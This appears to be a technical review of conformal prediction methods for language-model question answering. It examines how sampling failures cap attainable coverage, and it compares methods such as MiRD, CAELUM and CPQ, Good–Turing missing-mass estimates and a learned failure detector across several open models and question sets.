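But the threshold can rise high enough to remove no answers. With α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th lowest of the 99 scores. Only 79 scores are below 1, so the threshold is 1 and every sampled answer stays in the set. The table compares MiRD with the older practice of discarding failures before calibration, with misses counted among the 99 calibration questions and ties ignored.

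| α for removals | Misses with MiRD | Misses if the failures are discarded first | MiRD's tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 (20%) | 27 (27%) | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 24 (24%) | 39 (39%) | 40.8% |
| 0.30 | 29 (29%) | 43 (43%) | 44.7% |

The bound fits the method that discards failures much better than it fits MiRD. At α = 0.21 and above, MiRD gives the same threshold as the rule of Li, Hu and colleagues, which targets a total miss rate of α. The decomposition clearly explains where misses come from, but MiRD in effect counts the failures twice, once in the threshold and again in the bound.

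Hu and colleagues tested MiRD on TriviaQA, on questions about short passages and on real search queries, using eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Over 500 random splits, the average rates of sampling failure, removal and total misses stayed within their bounds. The result for sampling failures was almost guaranteed, because over many random splits the two halves have the same average failure rate, and the bound is the rate in one half plus a small amount. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the bound exceeded the measured rate by at most 0.0006.

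Because its sets are larger, MiRD also removed correct answers less often than ConU, which discards failures. Hu and colleagues defend the extra size by showing that sets were larger for questions whose top answer was wrong than for those whose top answer was right. This is weak support for the threshold, because a method that returned the whole sample would show the same pattern if the model's answers vary more on hard questions.

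### How low the ceiling can be

Azizi measured the ceiling directly for three small open models on six sets of questions, with 50 sampled answers per question and a coverage target of 90%. The tested method, CAELUM, ranks each cluster of answers by the share of sampled answers that fell into larger clusters, and loosens the threshold when the answers disagree more.

The table gives the matchability of each of the 18 pairs of model and question set. Coverage equaled matchability to three decimal places in all but two pairs, for which the table also shows coverage in brackets.

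| Questions | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (short instructions, some ambiguous) | 100% (93.5%) | 88.0% (85.9%) | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (real search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (search queries, some ambiguous) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
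| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

Only two pairs had a ceiling above 90%, and both met the target. The test sets had 60 to 150 questions each, so individual figures could easily be off by several points. But coverage and matchability come from the same questions, so this uncertainty doesn't weaken the agreement between them.

Coverage reaches the ceiling because CAELUM keeps the failures in its calibration data for this test. When failures exceed 10% of the questions, they usually push the threshold so high that CAELUM removes almost no answers. In a wider test of 30 pairs, 97.7% of sets contained every sampled answer cluster when Azizi turned off the adjustable part of the score. The adjustable part therefore had little room to change the sets. In the 18 main pairs, sets averaged about 2.21 answers with or without it.

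Users can't tell from a set's size whether it omits the correct answer. Gemma's sets for SimpleQA averaged only 1.66 answers, which looks like the output of a fairly confident model, but they omitted the correct answer on 79% of questions.

Sampling more answers raised the ceiling, but not by much. Azizi recomputed matchability using between 5 and 50 of the answers to each question. Among 26 pairs with matchability below 90% at five answers, using 50 raised it by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points. The first five extra answers added 2.2 points on average, while another five towards the end of the range added only 0.3. Repeated attempts at mathematics and programming problems had shown the same slowdown.

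With fresh answers to all 2,104 questions, matchability rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. The gain was 13.5 points on AmbigQA but only 1.6 points on SimpleQA, from 35.0% to 36.6%. Both models are small, so these figures don't apply to frontier models.

Adding answers from a different model may be more useful, since the ceiling applies only to the answers a method can choose from. In a pilot with four base models, average matchability was 62.9% for the base models, 71.3% for Phi-4, and 76.6% for their combined answers. But combining answers requires running both models on every question. When Azizi sent only half the questions to Phi-4, the best way of choosing them raised coverage from 62.3% to 67.4%.

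### The definition of a match

The proof holds for any fixed rule for deciding whether a sampled answer matches the reference answer, but the height of the ceiling depends on the rule. Hu and colleagues compared two rules for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Under their usual rule, an answer is correct if a language model scores its similarity to the reference above a threshold. Under the alternative, one of the two answers must entail the other, and neither may contradict the other. The table gives the sampling-failure rates.

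| Rule for a match | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |

Quadrupling the number of draws cuts the failure rate by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 cuts it by a factor of more than 12, although the model's answers are no better. With ten draws, a 99% coverage target is attainable under the loosest rule, but the highest attainable coverage under the 0.7 threshold is slightly below 90%.

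Model size also mattered more than the number of draws here. Under the entailment rule, five draws from Llama 3.1 70B failed on 6.9% of questions, a lower failure rate than with 20 draws from the 8B model.

A loose matching rule can produce perfect but meaningless results. Azizi reprocessed the same Qwen3-8B answers using four programs that turn text into vectors, with the same similarity thresholds. On PopQA, matchability was 53.6% with the default program, 76.2% with another and 100% with a third. The third program placed the answers so close together that they merged, which gave 100% coverage with one answer per prediction set on all three question sets tested, the best possible score.

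The default rule is lenient too. It accepts an answer if, for example, more than 25% of the distinct words in the answer and the reference appear in both. "Kevin Smith" would match "Kevin Macdonald", since one of the three distinct words is shared. One reference answer in PopQA consisted only of a flag emoji, which the software reduced to an empty text that matched everything. This affected only six of 10,520 labels.

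Azizi checked for missed matches by having a Gemini model review 4,118 cases in which the rule had found no match. The model found 168 matches, which raised matchability by 0 to 5 percentage points, depending on the pair. A second Gemini model agreed with only 73 of the 168. Nobody checked the matches the rule had accepted, so the true ceilings could well be lower than reported.

### Guarantees for questions with a correct sample

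Even when the ceiling is low, coverage can be guaranteed for questions that have a correct sample. Azizi proves that if the threshold is set using only calibration questions of this kind, the set keeps a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α for new questions of the same kind. In the example with 79 such calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 72nd lowest score, and coverage over all questions would be about 72%. ConU offered the same kind of guarantee in 2024.

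The trouble is that a user can't tell whether a new question has a correct sample. Azizi therefore trains a classifier on separate questions to predict it from the question alone, before the model gives any answers. The method sets its threshold using only the calibration questions that the classifier selects. If ρ is the share of selected questions that have no correct sample after all, the theorem states that

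1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among selected questions ≤ 1 − ρ.

The upper limit is the earlier ceiling, applied to the selected group. For the lower limit, by the conformal argument, the reference answer's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Some of those scores may belong to sampling failures, which the set cannot cover, so the proof subtracts ρ.

Suppose the classifier selects 60 of the 99 questions and six of the 60 are failures. Then ρ is about 0.10, and coverage in the group is between 80% and 90%. The 39 questions left out contain the other 14 failures, so the ceiling on their coverage is 64%. A user would also need to allow for uncertainty in ρ, since six failures among 60 questions are compatible with a true value from about 4% to 20%.

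Across 78 evaluations, average coverage was 74% in the selected group and 65% overall. The selected group's coverage was higher because the method picked easier questions, not because it covered more of the same ones. Coverage of the remaining questions was correspondingly lower.

The 78 evaluations are also a favourable selection. Azizi ran 120, using four random splits for each of 30 pairs of model and question set. In the other 42, the classifier had only one class of question to work with or ranked the calibration questions poorly, with an AUROC below 0.55. Azizi replaced the classifier's predictions in those 42 with true labels, which a real user would not have, and the 74% figure excludes them. Azizi also notes that the theorem does not apply to results filtered this way, because the filter uses the calibration questions' labels.

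A separate audit used all 120 splits without replacing any predictions. It varied how confident the classifier had to be before it selected a question.

| Required confidence | Questions selected | Selected questions without a correct sample (ρ) | Ceiling in the selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 16% | 84% |

Even at the strictest setting, the average ceiling is below 90%, and only about a fifth of the questions that have a correct sample are selected. In 16 of the 120 splits, this setting selects no questions.

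Better information about the question might help. PopQA records how popular each question's subject is, and Azizi added this popularity rating to a simple classifier that used features such as the question's length. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.80, and ρ fell from 29% to 24%. However, popularity ratings aren't normally available for a new question.

Much of what makes a question fail seems to be shared between models. Any two of the three main models matched on about 81% of questions in whether their samples contained a correct answer, compared with 50% to 53% expected by chance. A classifier trained on one model's results ranked another's almost as well, with an average AUROC of 0.78, against 0.80 for the original model. These tests reused the training questions, so they don't show how well the classifier would do on new ones. The classifier doesn't use the sampled answers,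 unlike a second detector that Azizi compared with the Good–Turing estimate.

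## November 2026: a test of whether estimated missing mass detects missing answers

CPQ gives the catch-all label to the questions with the highest Good–Turing estimates of missing mass. In November 2026, Azizi tested how well that estimate picks out the questions whose sample lacks the correct answer. Azizi also tested other scores and a detector trained to find such questions.

The test used 29 pairs of a model and a question set. The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and the six question sets were the same as in the matchability results. Azizi left out a thirtieth pair, Qwen3-8B on AmbigInst, because it had no sampling failures to detect. Each model gave 50 answers per question. Azizi checked these for the correct answer with the usual matching rule, and a Gemini model reviewed the cases with no match. On average, about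 a third of the 50-answer samples lacked the correct answer.

The target was 90% augmented coverage. For each pair, Azizi repeated the test with four random splits of the questions. Each split used a quarter of the questions for calibration and another quarter for testing. The splits reuse the same answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new samples.

### Ranking the failures

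The AUROC measures how well a score ranks sampling failures above questions with a correct sample, counting ties as half. The last column of the table gives the share of questions with a correct sample that the score would also flag when catching 90% of the failures.

| Score | What it uses | AUROC | False alarms when catching 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | the answers, the question and results from other pairs | 0.780 | 54% |
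| Entropy within rewordings | how much answers to the same wording differ | 0.696 | 64% |
| Question-only classifier | the question | 0.649 | 72% |
| One minus the top answer's share | the size of the largest cluster | 0.585 | 96% |
| Good–Turing estimate | the number of singletons | 0.550 | 100% |

The Good–Turing estimate ranks failures only slightly better than chance. A classifier that sees the question and none of the 50 answers does better.

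The 100% in the last row means that catching 90% of the failures requires flagging every question. That can only happen if more than a tenth of the failures share the lowest score, which is almost certainly zero. Singletons were rare in these samples. In the 18 main pairs, sets that kept nearly every cluster averaged about 2.2 answers. At least one cluster must therefore hold many of the 50 draws, so the average number of singletons per question was at most slightly above one. The average estimate of the missing mass was thus probably below 0.03, while the correct answer was missing about a third of the time.

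When most questions score zero, most comparisons between a failure and a success are ties, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. For example, if 25% of the failures and 15% of the other samples had exactly one singleton and the rest had none, the AUROC would be 0.55.

The entropy score avoids most ties because it doesn't use clusters. For each of a question's five rewordings, a program converts the ten answers into vectors and computes a ten-by-ten table of the similarities between them, each between 0 and 1. Dividing the table by ten makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the cluster shares in the entropy formula. The score is the average entropy over the five rewordings.

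Identical answers give an entropy of zero, and two entirely dissimilar answers give 0.69. Two answers whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 give 0.30, even though they would fall into one cluster because the cut-off is 0.7. The entropy therefore reflects small differences in wording or content that clustering discards. Similarly, McCabe and colleagues found that their softer count of meanings detected wrong answers better than a count of clusters did. The share of the top answer, which also depends on clusters, scored only 0.585. The Good–Turing estimate may therefore be weak partly because the grouping is coarse and partly because the estimate counts only singletons.

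Entropy also fails to flag some samples that lack the correct answer. The 36 Antwerp and 14 Madrid answers about the Museum of Bags and Purses have an entropy of 0.392, slightly lower than the 0.412 for the sample that correctly names Kevin Macdonald 48 times. In a separate evaluation of the three smaller models, entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 on PopQA but only 0.40 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, where failures were most common and more than half of the samples lacked the correct answer.

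### The learned detector

Azizi's detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It has 15 features:

- the entropy within rewordings, the entropy of all 50 answers together and the difference between the two
- the shares of the two largest clusters, and the gap between them
- the number of clusters, its reciprocal and the entropy of the cluster shares
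- the highest entropy among the five rewordings, and how much the entropies vary
- the probability of a correct sample, as predicted from the question alone
- the length of the question in characters and in words
- the share of answers in which the model refuses to answer.

The number of singletons is not among them. To score a pair, Azizi trained the detector on about 10,000 records from the other 29 pairs and used no labels from the pair itself. One detector can therefore be used on a pairing of model and question set that was not in its training data.

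However, all five models answered the same questions. When the detector scores Gemma's answers to a PopQA question, its training data usually include the other four models' results on that question. Models often fail on the same questions, so the detector's scores may partly reflect which questions are hard for all five. A user with a new question would not have those results.

Removing every pair from the same model family lowered the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.751, but models from other families had still answered the same questions. Two detectors that Azizi trained separately for each pair, with far fewer examples, scored 0.716 and 0.709. On new questions, the main detector could well score closer to these figures, which are only slightly better than entropy alone.

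### How often each rule adds the label

Azizi adds the label to a set whenever the score reaches a cut-off. The cut-off is the highest one that meets the condition Li, Hu and colleagues used, (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, on n calibration questions. A question counts as a miss if its set lacks the correct answer, unless the sample also lacks it and the set has the label. If no cut-off meets the condition, every set gets the label. The condition is strict when n is between about 25 and 62. At n = 25, it allows only one miss, or 4% of the questions, although α is 10%.

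The table compares three such rules with CPQ's calibration, which used all the calibration questions instead of half. A label is correct if the sample lacks the correct answer.

| Rule | Catch-all rate | Share of labels that are correct | Augmented coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Entropy within rewordings | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
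| CPQ's calibration | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

The first three rules use the same lists of sampled answers, which contain the correct answer for 65.2% of questions. With the detector, another 27.2% of questions get a correct label and 18.7% get an unnecessary one. With the Good–Turing estimate, 33.7% get a correct label, but 54.1% get an unnecessary one.

Users can trust a set that the detector has not labeled more than an average set. At most 14% of unlabeled sets lack the correct answer, compared with 35% of all sets. The 14% figure is still above the 10% that a user might expect from the coverage target.

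CPQ's calibration put the label in every set for 24 of the 29 pairs. For the other five, it appeared in about 12% of sets on average.

### Why CPQ put the label in every set

Azizi reports this count without explaining it, but CPQ's scores provide an explanation. CPQ scores the label at 2 minus the estimated missing mass, and a calibration question gets that score when its sample lacks the correct answer. The highest possible score is 2, which occurs when such a sample has no singletons and the estimated missing mass is therefore zero.

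With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, which is the tenth highest. If ten of the questions are failures with no singletons, the threshold is 2. The label's score on a new question can never exceed 2, so every set includes the label and every sampled answer.

One more failure can change the catch-all rate abruptly. Suppose only nine failures have no singletons, and another has one singleton among its 50 draws. That failure's estimated missing mass is 0.02, so its score is 1.98, which becomes the threshold. Only sets whose sample has at least one singleton then include the catch-all label. If 20% of samples do, a tenth failure without singletons would raise the catch-all rate from 20% to 100%.

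Every set gets the label once failures without singletons make up about a fraction α of the calibration questions. If a third of the questions are failures, this happens when about 30% of the failures have no singletons. The calibration sets in Azizi's test had 50 to 125 questions, so five to twelve failures without singletons were enough.

A model that repeats its wrong answers produces these failures. The museum question is an example, because neither Antwerp nor Madrid is a singleton. The count of 24 also fits this explanation. In 25 of the 29 pairs, more than 10% of samples lack the correct answer, which makes this outcome possible. The other four pairs are from AmbigInst, where failures occur less than 10% of the time, so CPQ would normally need no labels.

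Random numbers would have done better than the Good–Turing estimate here. Assigning labels at random would have required labeling a fraction 1 − α/f of sets, where f is the sampling-failure rate. This fraction averages roughly 60% over the pairs. CPQ needed labels in 85% of sets because it couldn't choose among questions with tied scores and had to label all of them. As a result, its augmented coverage was 98.7%, above the 90% target.

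Subtracting a small random number from each label's score would break the ties without affecting the guarantee. Given the AUROC of 0.55, the catch-all rate would probably fall to slightly below 60%. The detector's 46% would still be an improvement, but a much smaller one than in the published comparison.

### Objections to the comparison

Azizi did not reproduce CPQ's rule for deciding how many answers to draw, so the test covers only half of the method. The rule would probably not help when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the rule, if read to match its theorem, stops sampling when all the answers agree.

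Noorani and colleagues also averaged between 7 and 30 draws in their main experiments, fewer than the 50 here. The effect of using more draws depends on how the model spreads probability across answers. An answer with probability 0.1 is a singleton in 39% of ten-draw samples but in only 3% of 50-draw samples. For an answer with probability 0.01, the figures are 9% and 31%. At a 90% target, their catch-all rates were well below 100%, so the catch-all need not appear in every set.

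The rewordings may also have put the Good–Turing estimate at a disadvantage. If one rewording leads the model to a different answer, that answer can appear up to ten times, so it isn't a singleton. The estimate then misses the disagreement, while several of the detector's features can detect it. Azizi also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature would have produced more stray answers.

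Grouping could also have removed singletons. The models often answered in full sentences that repeated the question, and such sentences resemble each other even when they name different people or places. A program that compares whole sentences can therefore merge an answer given only once into a larger cluster. Noorani and colleagues grouped answers with a language model instead, and Azizi did not test CPQ with that method.

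A further objection is that the detector needs thousands of questions with known answers, while the Good–Turing estimate needs no training, though CPQ needs known answers for its calibration questions. But the entropy score also needs no training, and it reached the coverage target using the same 50 answers, with the label in 51% of sets.

### Larger and newer models

Matchability rose only slightly from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B when Azizi ran both with the same settings. The larger model still misses correct answers, so the quality of the estimate still matters. The table shows the change for each question set.

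| Questions | Number | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 304 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| TriviaQA | 300 | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| AmbigQA | 200 | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| OpenNQ | 300 | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| PopQA | 500 | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| All | 2,104 | 61.1% | 66.0% |

Quadrupling the model's size removed only about an eighth of the sampling failures. Azizi had turned off the models' reasoning mode, and leaving it on might have raised matchability.

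Sending difficult questions to a larger model didn't help much either. Azizi used the detector's score to decide which questions to send to Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. On SimpleQA, the tuning step resulted in no questions being sent. On PopQA, Qwen3-14B didn't turn any of the sets that would have needed the label into sets with a correct answer, and Qwen3-32B did so for at most 1.3% of questions.

A small pilot with a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, used 30 test questions from each of three datasets. Matchability was 77% on OpenNQ, 67% on PopQA and 63% on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is far above Qwen3-32B's 36.6%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although the pilot's set-up was different. The label still appeared in 82% of prediction sets. Only 36% of those labels were correct, barely more than the 31% expected from random labelling.

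None of these models is close to the frontier of late 2026. GPT-4o is the strongest model on which either paper tested the label, and Noorani and colleagues report its results only for targets of up to 80%. Current frontier models can probably produce more of the correct answers, which would raise matchability. It is unclear whether their remaining failures contain enough singletons for the Good–Turing estimate to detect them. The results of Tan and colleagues give some reason for doubt, because repeated wrong answers did not become rarer as models grew to 72 billion parameters.

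To detect such errors, Tan and colleagues also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise wrong answers from a model's internal activity. For errors that Llama 3.1 8B repeated on science questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79. They then gave the same answers to Qwen2.5-14B and trained another probe on its internal activity. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC to 0.87.

The second model can be smaller than the first. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. These probes score single answers rather than whole samples, and they require labelled training questions and access to a model's internals. Such a score could replace the Good–Turing estimate in CPQ, and it would not depend on the model giving a stray answer.
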